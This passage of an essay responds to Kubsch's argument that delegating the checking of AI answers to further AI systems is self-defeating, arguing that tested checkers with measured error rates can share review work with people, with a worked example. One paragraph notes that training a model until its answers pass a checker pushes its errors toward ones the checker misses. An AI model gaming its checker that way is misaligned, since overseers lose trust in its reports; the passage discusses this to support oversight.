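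Better systems still leave some work for the user. The tenant has to tell the chatbot that she painted her bedroom red, and she knows better than the company how much £600 matters to her. As errors become rarer, people get worse at noticing the ones that remain. The company may have less reason than its users to worry about errors that nobody discovers.

### Handing the judgement to another AI

Kubsch argues that a user who leaves the whole check to a second AI system, perhaps for lack of time or knowledge, still has to decide whether to accept that system's output, such as "the answer is correct". Asking a third system about the second raises the same question. If the user finally accepts an output without any reason to trust it, nobody has evaluated the original answer. He concludes that delegating the final judgement is possible but "self-defeating".

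This is true of an untested checker. Adding more untested systems may produce more agreement, but the user still won't know how often the systems are all wrong together.

A tested checker, by contrast, has a record that gives the user a reason to accept its output, much as mathematicians have a reason to accept a proof that Lean has checked. Kubsch's own standard is that a calibrated person makes good use of the evidence they have, and a checker's measured error rate is part of that evidence.

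Automated checkers can also distinguish errors from correct work better than people can. Park and colleagues' results for missing steps in explanations imply a sensitivity of about 0.7 for people and about 1.3 for an AI model prompted to look for them. The comparison is rough because the people and the model may not have judged the same explanations. The model also raised far too many alarms to be useful without someone to review them.

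A person and an automated checker can divide the work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the checker flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 correct answers. The person then examines 125 answers instead of 1,000. If they judge all 125 correctly, 20 errors remain among the 875 unflagged answers, or about 2.3%. A tired reviewer who read all 1,000 answers and caught half of the errors would leave 50.

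The calculation depends on the checker doing as well in use as it did in the test. It may do worse on a new subject or when the model it checks is updated. If developers train a model until its answers pass the checker, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones the checker can't detect, just as training on human ratings can favour errors that people miss. Whoever runs the checker should therefore keep sending a random sample of the answers it approves to a person, who checks them against something other than an AI system's opinion.

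Kubsch's regress then ends with people who test the checker, rather than with a user who has to judge every answer. That makes sense when the user only needs a result, but it doesn't help students learn, since they would be handing over the thinking the exercise was meant to make them do.

The company can confirm that the court decision exists, show the tenant the paragraph that supports the answer, and publish how often its checker misses an error. She can then spend her time reading that paragraph and deciding whether it applies to a flat with a dark red bedroom.
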